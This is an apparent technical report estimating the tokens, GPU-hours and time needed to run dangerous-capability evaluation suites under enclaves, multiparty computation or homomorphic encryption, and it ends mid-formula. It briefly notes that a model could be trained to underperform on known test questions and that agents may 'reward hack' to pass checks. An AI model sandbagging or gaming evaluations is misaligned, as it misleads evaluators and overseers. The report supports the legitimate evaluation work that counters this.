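# Estimating the cost of a full dangerous-capability evaluation suite under secure computation

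## What a private dangerous-capability evaluation involves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause large-scale harm, or could cause it by acting on its own. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, and they increasingly let outside organisations run them too. An outside test needs both the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers produced by training, and the evaluator's test questions. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep the questions secret. Secure computation is a family of techniques for running a program on data that the people involved cannot all see. It allows the test to run without either side giving its secret to the other, but it costs more than an ordinary run, and how much more depends heavily on the technique.

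Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list the usual subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous operation. The whole set of tests is called a suite, and each question or task in it is an item. Items vary widely in size. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers multiple-choice virology questions with images, which a model can answer in a few lines. It also covers an RNA sequence design task in which the model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to a million tokens (pieces of text). Anthropic ran this task eight times per model. The cyber tests measure whether the model can find and exploit flaws in software, and the autonomy tests measure how close it comes to doing the work of Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic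 did no dedicated chemical-weapons testing on this model and relied on monitoring and blocking filters instead. OpenAI's suite for GPT-5.5 is similar, with sections on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and outside testing by the American and British government institutes and the security firm Irregular.

### The two secrets

An evaluator's first concern is contamination. Once test questions reach a training set, a good score may show only that the model has seen them before. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Leaks can also lower scores. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is convenient for the developer, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the questions could train its model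 to underperform on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the conditions of an emissions test and behaved differently outside it. The paper adds that a good question about cyberattacks or pathogens may itself contain information that should not circulate.

The usual testing method protects none of this. Outside evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and a developer that hosts the interface can read every prompt. Some developers offer to keep no logs, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. They note that, for this reason, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*,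 a public record of safety tests, also relies on items that the company keeps private to keep them out of training data.

Developers refuse the obvious remedy, which is to give the evaluator a copy of the model, because the weights could leak. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where they could not be recalled, as Hurel and colleagues recount. A leak from this kind of test would be even more serious, because evaluators want the version of the model without safeguards, to see what it can do when it does not refuse. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

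Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side requires something that the other wants to keep private. A plain question-and-answer test is easier than that definition suggests. The evaluator needs the model's answers but not its weights, and the developer has no real need to read the questions. Only the calculation uses both the weights and the questions, so it could be done with secure computation. Evaluations that study a model's internal workings, or that retrain it, are harder to do this way because the evaluator needs to see part of what the developer is hiding.

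Some approaches avoid secure computation. If the two sides could agree on a neutral intermediary, it could hold both secrets. Evaluators could also work inside the developer's offices. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site work but consider it unfeasible for now. GovAI reports that chief executives have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Working on-site gives evaluators a much better view of the developer, but it does not by itself stop the developer from seeing the test items.

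### One question, token by token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the harmless item "Name the enzyme that unwinds DNA." might be eight tokens, and its answer, "Helicase", might be three (Hel, ic, ase) plus a marker that ends the text.

In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the eight prompt tokens. Because all eight are available from the start, the hardware can process them together in a single pass through the model's layers, which produces a score for every possible next token. "Hel" scores highest. In the next stage, decode, the model processes "Hel" to get "ic", then "ic" to get "ase", then "ase" to get the end marker. These three passes cannot overlap because each depends on the previous pass's output.

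In each layer the model also computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens draw on. The KV cache stores them. With the cache, the model processes 8 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11 tokens in the example. Without it, every pass would reprocess the whole text, for a total of 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 = 38 tokens. The difference hardly matters for one word, but for a 1,000-token answer to the same question the totals are 1,007 and 507,500.

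Whatever protects the run must also protect the cache for as long as the attempt lasts. The model computes the cache from the prompt and the weights, so anyone who could read it would learn something about both.

### Three ways to run the question in private

An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Typically a cloud company operates the machine, and either the developer or the evaluator launches the enclave and pays for it. In Trask and colleagues' design, the only privilege this gives the launching party is the power to switch the enclave off. The chip produces an attestation, which is a fingerprint of the loaded software signed with a key that traces back to secrets the manufacturer burned into the chip. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the one they expected before they send in the weights and the helicase question over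 encrypted connections. Inside the enclave, the model works on ordinary numbers, so prefill and decode run much as they would anywhere else. The answer goes to whichever side the two agreed on. Both sides have to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company will not collude, and that the agreed software has no security hole. One company can fill several of these roles. When Trask and colleagues tested a Google model this way, Google also ran the cloud and the service that verified the attestation.

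Multiparty computation (MPC) replaces the special chip with several servers under separate control. The developer splits each weight into random-looking shares, and the evaluator does the same with the question. If numbers wrap around at 100, a weight of 7 could become 62 on one server and 45 on another. The shares add up to 107, which wraps around to 7, but neither share alone reveals the weight. The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them. Some steps of a language model, such as the one that turns attention scores into proportions, take many rounds of messages. The servers repeat the computation for each token of the answer ("Hel", "ic" and "ase"), keeping the KV cache in shares throughout, and the evaluator then combines the shares of the answer. This hides the question and the weights from each server, but reveals the size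 of the model and roughly how long the texts are. The developer and evaluator can act as the two servers themselves. If they use outside servers, they must trust those servers not to pool their shares.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The evaluator encrypts the question with a key that only it holds and sends the ciphertext to the developer, who runs the model on a machine it operates and keeps the weights there. The developer sees only ciphertext, including an encrypted KV cache, and returns encrypted scores for the next token. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator decrypts the scores, picks a token, encrypts it and sends it back for the next pass. Every operation adds a little noise to a ciphertext, and the machine must refresh the ciphertext before the noise makes the message unrecoverable. This refresh, called bootstrapping,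 is computationally intensive. The evaluator relies on two things to keep the question secret: the mathematical assumption that certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points are too hard to solve, and the software that implements the scheme. It does not have to rely on a chip maker or independent servers.

None of the three hides what the answers reveal. Hurel and colleagues count "distillation", in which someone trains a copy of a model on its outputs, as a form of model theft, and it works equally well on answers from an enclave. Raw scores reveal more than text does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that an evaluator could use a model's log-probabilities, a form of those scores, to infer its size and architecture. The simple FHE arrangement reveals this kind of information at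 every token. A developer might therefore insist that the token choice, or even the grading, also be protected, which would add to the cost.

### What a price has to include

A price for one technique is comparable with a price for another only if the two buy comparable protection, and often they do not. Protecting the prompt and protecting the weights are separate jobs:

| Set-up | The prompt leaks if | The weights leak if |
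|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface run by the developer | the developer looks | someone breaks into the developer's servers |
| Enclave in a third party's cloud | cloud company and chip maker collude, the chip's secrets get out, or the agreed software has a hole | the same happens |
| MPC on three outside servers (common design) | any two servers pool their shares | the same happens |
| FHE on the developer's machine | someone breaks the encryption or steals the evaluator's key | someone breaks into the developer's servers, or the returned ciphertexts carry traces of the weights |

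FHE in this form gives the prompt strong protection but adds none for the weights, which stay with the developer. If the evaluator wanted to run the test on its own machines, the developer would also have to encrypt the weights, which requires a different and heavier computation. The overhead of MPC varies for the same reason. It is lower when one server holds the weights in the clear than when all the servers hold only shares, because less data has to be hidden.

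The faster MPC protocols assume that parties are semi-honest, meaning they follow every step but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A malicious party departs from the protocol. For example, a server might alter a message to corrupt the answer, or an evaluator might send malformed data designed to extract the weights. Protocols that withstand this include extra checks, which add computation time and network traffic. Plain FHE doesn't verify which model was run, so the developer could run a weaker model on the encrypted question, and the evaluator would decrypt a well-formed answer without noticing.

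Bucknall and colleagues describe the commercial incentive for developers to swap one model version for another between test and release. Even an MPC protocol with full protection against cheating guarantees only a correct calculation on the weights the developer supplied, not that customers will get those weights. Enclaves are closer to solving this, because attestation already covers the software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy also names the approved model version. With any of the techniques, someone still has to compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with one of the released weights.

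### A bulk job with a deadline

A technique that is too slow for chat may be acceptable for an evaluation suite, because nobody is waiting to read each answer. The suite consists of many independent attempts, each of them one try at one item. It doesn't matter whether one answer takes a second or an hour if the rest of the suite is still running. The operator can therefore process attempts in batches on the same hardware and choose the batch size that minimizes the total cost.

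But the total has to arrive in time to inform the developer's decision on release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before that decision, so a suite may have to run more than once. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

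Separate attempts can run in parallel, so adding machines speeds up most of the work, but the tokens within a single answer must be generated one after another. The longest chain is the time taken by the longest such sequence of steps. If a secure technique needed one minute per output token, a 10,000-token answer would take 10,000 minutes, or just under seven days, on any number of machines. Agent tasks lengthen the chain because one attempt may contain dozens of turns, in which the model issues a command, waits for a tool to respond and processes the response before continuing.

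## How to count the tokens in an evaluation suite

A model's work on a suite grows with the number of tokens it reads and writes, so a cost estimate starts with a token count. The count is a multiplication:

tokens = items × attempts × turns × tokens per turn

A plain question has one turn, while an attempt at an agent task can have hundreds. The evaluator needs to add up prompt tokens and output tokens separately, because a token costs a different amount in prefill than in decode.

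Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises, is a good worked example. In each exercise the model gets a description and some files, types commands into a Linux machine and looks for a secret string, the "flag", that proves it broke in. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) gave most models one attempt per exercise of up to 15 turns, with at most 6,000 prompt tokens and 2,000 output tokens per turn. That caps the set at 40 × 1 × 15 × 6,000 = 3.6 million prompt tokens and 40 × 1 × 15 × 2,000 = 1.2 million output tokens per model. An attempt ended early if the model submitted an answer, so the real totals were probably lower.

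Minor settings can change these totals a lot. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, often returned nothing within 2,000 tokens, so Zhang and colleagues raised its limit to 32,768. This increased the model's maximum total output from 1.2 million tokens to almost 20 million.

Many of the 6,000 prompt tokens were text that the model had already processed, because at every turn the agent software resent the task description and the last three rounds of responses and tool output. A count of processed tokens can therefore be far larger than a count of new tokens, and it is not always clear which of the two a published figure is.

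### How big real suites are

Multiple-choice tests have the most items. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 four-choice questions, but *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023, revised after WMDP came out) gives 3,668. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 1,273 for biology and 408 for chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity if the smaller total is right.

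These questions need almost no output. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a chemistry test scored by likelihood, meaning that the testing software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four options. This takes only one pass over the prompt, and the model doesn't have to write anything. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, is much smaller, at a few hundred questions, but many of them include images, which also use prompt tokens.

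Newer question sets tend to ask for longer answers. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to the LAB-Bench test of biology research skills, asks for open responses, and some of its tasks depend on files or on looking things up. The format matters for a cost estimate because an open response can easily be hundreds of times longer than a letter from A to D.

Agent suites have far fewer items but use far more tokens on each. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, has 228 tasks in its current suite (METR, 2026). It estimates that 31 of them would take a skilled person eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all. Six runs on each of 228 tasks would make 1,368, so either the 1,000 is a rough figure or some tasks are not part of the main run. METR mentions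 a token limit on each run but does not give its size there.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its token limits. It uses capture-the-flag tasks like those in Cybench, and also "ranges", which are simulated networks that the model has to attack in many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes five runs per capture-the-flag task for recent models, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the easier tasks and up to 50 million on the harder ones. On a 32-step range called "The Last Ones", which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours, the model finished three of its ten attempts. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, so this range alone could have used up to a billion.

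AISI uses such large budgets because models can complete some tasks only with many tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the capture-the-flag tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and none finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. AISI's rough rule is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of cyber task that one recent model could do with 80% reliability rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. An evaluator that sets a low limit to save money may therefore conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

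Separate counts of prompt and output tokens are hard to find, but there is one for MLE-bench, in which a model enters 75 past machine-learning competitions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, published on Hugging Face in 2026, reports that o1-preview used 127.5 million prompt tokens and 15 million output tokens in one pass over all 75. That averages 1.7 million prompt tokens and 0.2 million output tokens per competition.

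| Suite | Items | Attempts per item | Limit or use per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 3,668 or 4,157 | 1 | one choice out of four |
| Cybench, original paper | 40 | 1 or 3 | 15 turns of up to 6,000 tokens in and 2,000 out |
| METR time-horizon tasks | 228 | 6 | token limit of unstated size |
| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | 78 in one analysis | 5 | 2.5 million or 50 million tokens |
| AISI range "The Last Ones" | 1 | 10 | 100 million tokens |
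| MLE-bench with o1-preview | 75 | 1 per pass | average of 1.7 million tokens in, 0.2 million out |
| RNA design task, Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 8 | up to 1 million tokens |

No developer seems to publish the token total for its whole dangerous-capability suite. Some parts of these suites also do not fit the formula. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists expert red teaming and "uplift trials", which measure how much the model helps people with a task. Participants in these trials wait for each answer, so the trials cannot run as a bulk job. The estimates below cover only the automated part.

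### The reference suite

With no published total to start from, the reference suite is an assumption in round numbers. It has three parts:

| Part | Items | Attempts | Turns | New prompt tokens per turn | Output tokens per turn | Prompt total | Output total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 1 | 1.5 million | 5,000 |
| Long answers | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 500 | 4,000 | 5 million | 40 million |
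| Agent tasks | 100 | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Whole suite | | | | | | 106.5 million | 140 million |

The total is 246.5 million new tokens. The agent tasks make up about 3% of the attempts (500 of 15,500) but 81% of the tokens.

The estimate for the short questions is the best supported. Five thousand questions is roughly the size of WMDP plus a few smaller tests. Three hundred prompt tokens should be plenty for a question with four options, though not for one with an image or a pasted laboratory protocol. Counting a single output token is right only if the model answers straight away. If it reasons first, as the newest models usually do, the output count for this part is far too low.

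The assumptions about long answers rest on much less evidence. Ten attempts per item is fairly high but not unusual, since AISI used ten runs on the easier capture-the-flag tasks for its older models. The figure of 4,000 output tokens is closer to a guess. That is enough for a detailed written protocol with some reasoning before it, but experience with o1-preview on Cybench suggests that a model on a high reasoning setting could use several times as many.

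For the agent tasks, 100 items is between AISI's 78 and METR's 228, and five attempts matches AISI and is close to METR's six. The number of turns is harder to check. Two hundred is more than 13 times the 15 that Cybench allowed in 2024. Without step-by-step hints, no model in Cybench solved a task that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes. Models now work on tasks that would take a person a day, and 15 turns would be too few for those.

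This part also has the longest chain, at 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 output tokens per attempt. At one minute per token, one attempt would take 139 days.

### Reading the same transcript 200 times

The table counts each prompt token once, which is correct only if the operator keeps the KV cache between turns. If the operator discards the cache while a tool is running, perhaps to free memory for another attempt, the model must reprocess the whole transcript at the start of the next turn.

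In the reference suite, the first turn has a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The second has 3,000, made up of the first prompt, the 1,000 tokens the model wrote in reply and 1,000 new tokens from the tool. The third has 5,000, and the 200th has 399,000. Adding them up gives

1,000 × (1 + 3 + 5 + … + 399) = 1,000 × 200² = 40 million

because the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². So one attempt processes 40 million prompt tokens where 0.2 million would have done, and the 500 attempts together process 20 billion where 100 million would have done. The output stays at 100 million in both cases. (This assumes that the model still has a cache within each turn.)

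Other suites will have different amounts of text coming in and going out. If each of *T* turns brings *p* new prompt tokens and produces *g* output tokens, the prompt tokens processed without a cache between turns are

*p* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2 + *g* × *T*(*T* − 1)/2

Because of the *T*² term in this expression, doubling the number of turns in an attempt roughly quadruples the prompt tokens if there is no cache, whereas with the cache the token count only about doubles.

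Agent software can also shorten the transcript. Cybench's agent kept only the task description and the last three turns. On the reference suite, that would limit each prompt to about 6,000 tokens plus the description, or roughly 1.2 million tokens per attempt and 600 million for all 500. This is a thirty-third of the 20 billion, but still six times the count with a cache. A cache helps little when old turns are deleted. Each stored key and value depends on the text before it, so deleting a turn invalidates those stored for all later text. The agent also can no longer see what it did four or more turns ago. Some shortening may still be unavoidable, because the full transcript reaches 400,000 tokens, more than many small models can take in.

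Rereading also affects how to interpret AISI's budgets. AISI plots success against total tokens consumed but does not say in its summaries whether a token counts again each time the model rereads it. If it does, a budget of 2.5 million tokens would run out after about 49 turns at the reference suite's pace, 50 million after about 223, and 100 million after about 315. The reference attempt, with 40.2 million input and output tokens, would fit within the 50 million budget. It would also exceed the 30 million that "The Last Ones" required, so the agent part would be a fair stand-in for tasks that take a person up to about a day.

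If AISI counts each token only once, one hundred million tokens would cover 50,000 turns, and a reference attempt of 0.4 million new tokens would use far less than even the budget for the easier tasks. AISI probably counts the full prompt of every call, since usage meters normally do. The available evidence on agents also fits this reading. MLE-bench used 8.5 prompt tokens for every output token, and DoiT, a cloud-services company, summarises a preprint on coding agents in which prompt tokens made up most of the bill. But this is still an inference. Anyone who copies a published budget into a cost estimate needs to know what the budget counts. For "The Last Ones", the billion tokens across ten attempts could include as few as 6.3 million new tokens at the reference pace.

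### Which assumption moves the total most

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows where an evaluator should spend effort on getting the numbers right:

| Change to the reference suite | Tokens added to the 246.5 million |
|---|---|
| Twice as many short questions | 1.5 million |
| 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each short answer | 10 million |
| Long answers twice as long | 40 million |
| Twice as many agent tasks, attempts or turns, with the cache kept | 200 million |
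| No KV cache kept between turns | 19,900 million |
| No KV cache kept between turns, and twice as many turns | about 80,000 million |

The cache affects the total far more than anything else. Losing it between turns multiplies the total by about 82, far more than any plausible error in the number of questions would. An ordinary inference service can store or rebuild the cache easily enough that evaluators rarely think about it. Under secure computation, the cache needs protection even while a tool runs, so an evaluator should find out whether a technique can keep the cache between turns before refining any other number.

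The next input is the number of turns, which is the hardest to predict. In the preprint that DoiT summarises, token use varied by up to 30 times between runs. The software around the model adds further variation. The Hugging Face article cites a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks differed by a factor of 33 depending on how the agent was set up. An average from another team's agent may therefore be badly wrong. Running a few dozen attempts on practice tasks and logging the turns would give a much better figure. If those tasks are not secret, the evaluator can do this through the developer's ordinary interface, without secure computation.

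The suite's token count grows in proportion to the number of model versions tested. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots of a model during training before it judges the release candidate, and it also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. If an outside evaluator ran the full reference suite on three versions instead of one, the total would rise from 246.5 million new tokens to about 740 million.

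### Grading, failed runs and rehearsals

The token count for the reference suite covers one clean pass over one version of the model. A real evaluation uses more tokens, and some of them need no protection.

Grading uses no tokens for the short questions or for any agent task that ends in a flag, because a simple program can check the answer. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual way to grade long answers, in which a second language model marks each answer against a rubric written by experts, after AISI has calibrated its marks against human ones. If the rubric is 500 tokens long, the grader reads 500 tokens of question, 500 of rubric and 4,000 of answer, and might write a 100-token verdict. Over 10,000 answers, that makes 50 million prompt tokens and 1 million output tokens, which adds about a fifth to the suite.

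Checking the agent runs could take more tokens. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may contain "reward hacks", where a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and people then review the flagged runs. If a language model read all 500 transcripts of the reference suite once in full, it would process 500 × 400,000 = 200 million prompt tokens, as many as the agent tasks themselves.

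If the evaluator receives the answers, it can grade them on its own machines at the ordinary price. If the developer insists on protecting the grading too, the grader's tokens count toward the secure-computation total.

Failed runs are harder to keep out of that total. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but they typically take at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. If a fraction *f* of attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, and the evaluator repeats each one until it works, the number of attempts goes up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). With 10% failures, the 500 agent attempts become about 556. The Hugging Face article reports test environment errors in roughly 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks, AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. At that rate, 500 attempts would become 833, and the agent part would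 grow from 200 million new tokens to 333 million. This is close to a worst case, because some runs survive an error and others break before using many tokens.

Refusals add less to the token count. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, only one model refused any WMDP questions. It refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, about 15 in all, so asking them again would cost almost nothing.

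Before the real run, the evaluator also has to tune the setup to get the model's best performance. METR does this on a small separate set of tasks, where it picks the agent software and fixes avoidable failures. AISI also separates its practice tasks from its test tasks, since tuning on the test tasks can inflate the score. Neither reports how many tokens this takes. Five rounds of tuning on ten practice tasks, with two attempts per task in each round, would come to 100 agent attempts, or a fifth of the agent part. As with the pilot runs, the evaluator can send practice tasks that are not secret through the ordinary interface.

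### What ordinary runs have cost

Published prices for unprotected runs roughly indicate the baseline cost, which secure computation would multiply. Most of these prices come from general benchmarks, because evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely publish what they spend.

The Hugging Face article collects many of these prices. HELM, a large set of mostly short-answer tests from 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 per model through paid interfaces. For agents, the article cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages $1.84 per attempt, but costs varied widely. A full run of GAIA, a test of general assistant skills, cost from $7.80 to $2,829 depending on the model and the agent software.

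Tests of AI research ability are closer to what a dangerous-capability suite contains, and they cost more. One pass over MLE-bench with o1-preview cost about $5,500. Roughly half of that, $2,700, paid for the graphics processors on which the agent trained its own small models, an expense that a token count leaves out. An evaluator can usually run the agent's tools on its own machines without protection, because the tools hold the evaluator's own files and the commands the model has sent. Secure computation therefore need not increase this half of the cost.

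PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 published machine-learning papers, and a full evaluation costs about $9,500. Of this estimate, $8,000 is for the agent's use of o1 and $1,320 is for grading with o3-mini, a cheap model. The article estimates that grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20, which is about twice the cost of the agent.

AISI gives a price for one hard task. It reports that a model found a five-step attack on a misconfigured computer system for under £150 in tokens, and that the whole project, in which AISI tried several models, used less than £1,000.

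Questions can cost far more to develop than to run. Li and colleagues report that developing WMDP cost over $200,000, and that was for questions they meant to publish. An evaluator whose private questions leak has to pay for new ones, so it may accept a large markup on a cheap run to keep its questions secret.

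## How to turn token counts into machine time, money and energy

Converting a token count into money or energy requires the machine time per token. Papers often report latency instead, the time a request waits for its answer, which can be hundreds of times longer than the machine time used. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, sent ten requests per second to Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model ran without confidential-computing protection on one H100, the NVIDIA data-centre GPU used for most of the figures below. Answers took 315 seconds to arrive on average, including 280 seconds before the first token. Most of this was probably queueing, because in a second test the GPU never finished more than about 1.5 requests per second. The figures imply answers of about 1,000 tokens, and the GPU produced 1,459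 tokens per second across all requests, so each answer used about 0.7 seconds of GPU time despite taking about five minutes to arrive.

### From latency to GPU-seconds

To turn a latency into a cost, leave out the queueing, then count the GPUs at work and the requests that shared them:

GPU-seconds per token = seconds per token × number of GPUs ÷ requests processed together

Suppose one GPU working on a single request takes 0.08 seconds per token. Each token uses 0.08 GPU-seconds, and a 4,000-token answer takes 320 seconds. If eight GPUs split the same request, they have to exchange intermediate results, so each token might take 0.016 seconds instead of the ideal 0.01. The answer then arrives in 64 seconds, an 80% shorter wait, but each token uses 0.016 × 8 = 0.128 GPU-seconds, which raises the bill by 60%.

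A chat service might accept that tradeoff, but an evaluator running a bulk job would do better to have one GPU work on ten requests at once. If each request then produced a token every 0.1 seconds, each token would use 0.01 GPU-seconds, an eighth of the original amount.

The gap on real machines is larger. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s with one request at a time. Their power and energy readings imply about 97 tokens per second, or 0.08 GPU-seconds per token. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists 17,464 tokens per second for a model of that size on eight H100s under heavy load, which is less than 0.0005 GPU-seconds per token. The second test used 8-bit weights, which explains some of this 180-fold difference, but most of it comes from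 serving many requests at once.

Extra hardware can also raise the bill when it sits partly idle. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) calculates a price per token by dividing a machine's hourly cloud price by the number of tokens it produced in an hour. On Intel server processors, this price fell as the researchers rented more cores, up to about 32. Beyond that, speed barely improved, so each further core raised the price per token.

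### Total time and the longest chain

The suite can't finish before its machines have done all the work, and it can't finish before its longest attempt does:

total time = the larger of (total GPU-hours ÷ GPUs available) and (longest chain)

This is the best case. If the operator never leaves a GPU idle while an attempt is waiting to start, the actual time will be at most the sum of those two quantities. Starting the longest attempts first keeps the actual time close to the best case.

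For an agent task, the longest chain is

turns × (time to process the new prompt + output tokens per turn × seconds per token + time the tool takes)

This example uses an invented rate of 1 second per output token and ignores prompts and tools. At that rate, a 4,000-token answer takes 4,000 seconds, or 1.1 hours. An agent attempt in the reference suite has 200,000 output tokens, so it takes 2.3 days, and renting more machines does not shorten it.

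If each GPU works on one request at a time, the suite's 140 million output tokens take 38,900 GPU-hours at this rate. The job lasts 16 days with 100 GPUs and 2.3 days with 700. Using more than 700 would not shorten it further, because the longest chain also takes 2.3 days.

The same calculation can start from a deadline and give the maximum time per output token. For the agent tasks, the maximum is 3 seconds if the evaluator has one week and about 12 seconds if they have four. A technique that exceeds the limit can't finish these tasks in time, however much the evaluator spends, although it might still be fast enough for the short questions.

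### Why batching makes decode cheap

To generate a token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle while it does. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 16 GB. An H100 can read at most 3,350 GB per second, according to *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), so one request can't get more than about 209 tokens per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that the maximum speed is memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights.

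If 32 requests are waiting for their next token, the GPU can read each layer's weights once and apply them to all 32. Each step takes slightly longer, but it produces 32 tokens instead of one. Prefill gains much less from batching, because the tokens of a single prompt already share one reading of the weights. *Understanding Efficiency* shows this difference in its 2026 measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, where the energy per output token fell as the batch grew but the energy per prompt token stayed constant.

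Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, an open model of the size used in this comparison, running on one H100 with answers of up to 256 tokens. The last column below applies the measured rates to the output of the reference suite.

| Requests processed together | Output tokens per second | Latency in seconds | GPU-hours for 140 million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
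| 1 | 139.6 | 1.83 | 279 |
| 8 | 947 | 1.92 | 41 |
| 32 | 3,377 | 2.13 | 11.5 |
| 128 | 10,230 | 2.82 | 3.8 |
| Continuous batching | 17,686 | 6.54 | 2.2 |

Increasing the batch from one request to 128 made each request about 50% slower but increased the GPU's total throughput 73-fold. Continuous batching keeps the batch full by admitting a new request whenever an earlier one finishes.

The serving software makes almost as much difference as the batch size. In a separate test with the same model and GPU, Verma got 24.1 tokens per second from the widely used Hugging Face library with one request at a time, 653.5 with batches of 32, and 13,392.5 from vLLM, a program built for serving many requests. An overhead factor in a secure-computation paper therefore means little without the baseline's tokens per second. A protected system that produces 10 tokens per second has an overhead of 2.4 times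 against the slowest of these baselines and more than 1,300 times against the fastest.

### The unprotected baseline

Prompt tokens need a separate rate, which can be derived from *Energy Use of AI Inference*. It lists throughput for the same 70-billion-parameter model at different text lengths. Eight H100s produced 17,464 tokens per second with 128 prompt tokens and 2,048 output tokens per request, but only 1,840 with those lengths reversed. Both rates must count only output tokens, because otherwise the second would be implausibly low. A request therefore took up 2,048 ÷ 17,464 = 0.117 seconds of the server's time in the first test and 128 ÷ 1,840 = 0.070 seconds in the second. Solving for the time per token gives about 0.000055 seconds for an output token and 0.000031 for a prompt token, so a prompt token takes a little over half as long.

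If the same ratio holds for the 8-billion-parameter model, the GPU can process about 32,000 prompt tokens per second. Counting operations gives a similar rate. The model needs about 16 billion operations per token, and the GPU can do at most 989 trillion per second, so at half its peak speed it would process about 31,000 tokens per second. If we round down to 30,000 per second, the suite's 106.5 million prompt tokens take about 1 GPU-hour.

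With continuous batching, the whole reference suite needs 2.2 + 1.0 = 3.2 GPU-hours. This short-text baseline is the right figure to compare with secure-computation speeds, because secure-computation tests mostly use short texts too. For example, *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompt tokens and 128 output tokens in its throughput tests.

It is far too low for the suite as defined, however, because of the agent tasks. Every request needs room in GPU memory for its own KV cache, and each new token requires reading that whole cache. Requests can share the weights but not the cache. Verma gives the size per token as

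2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

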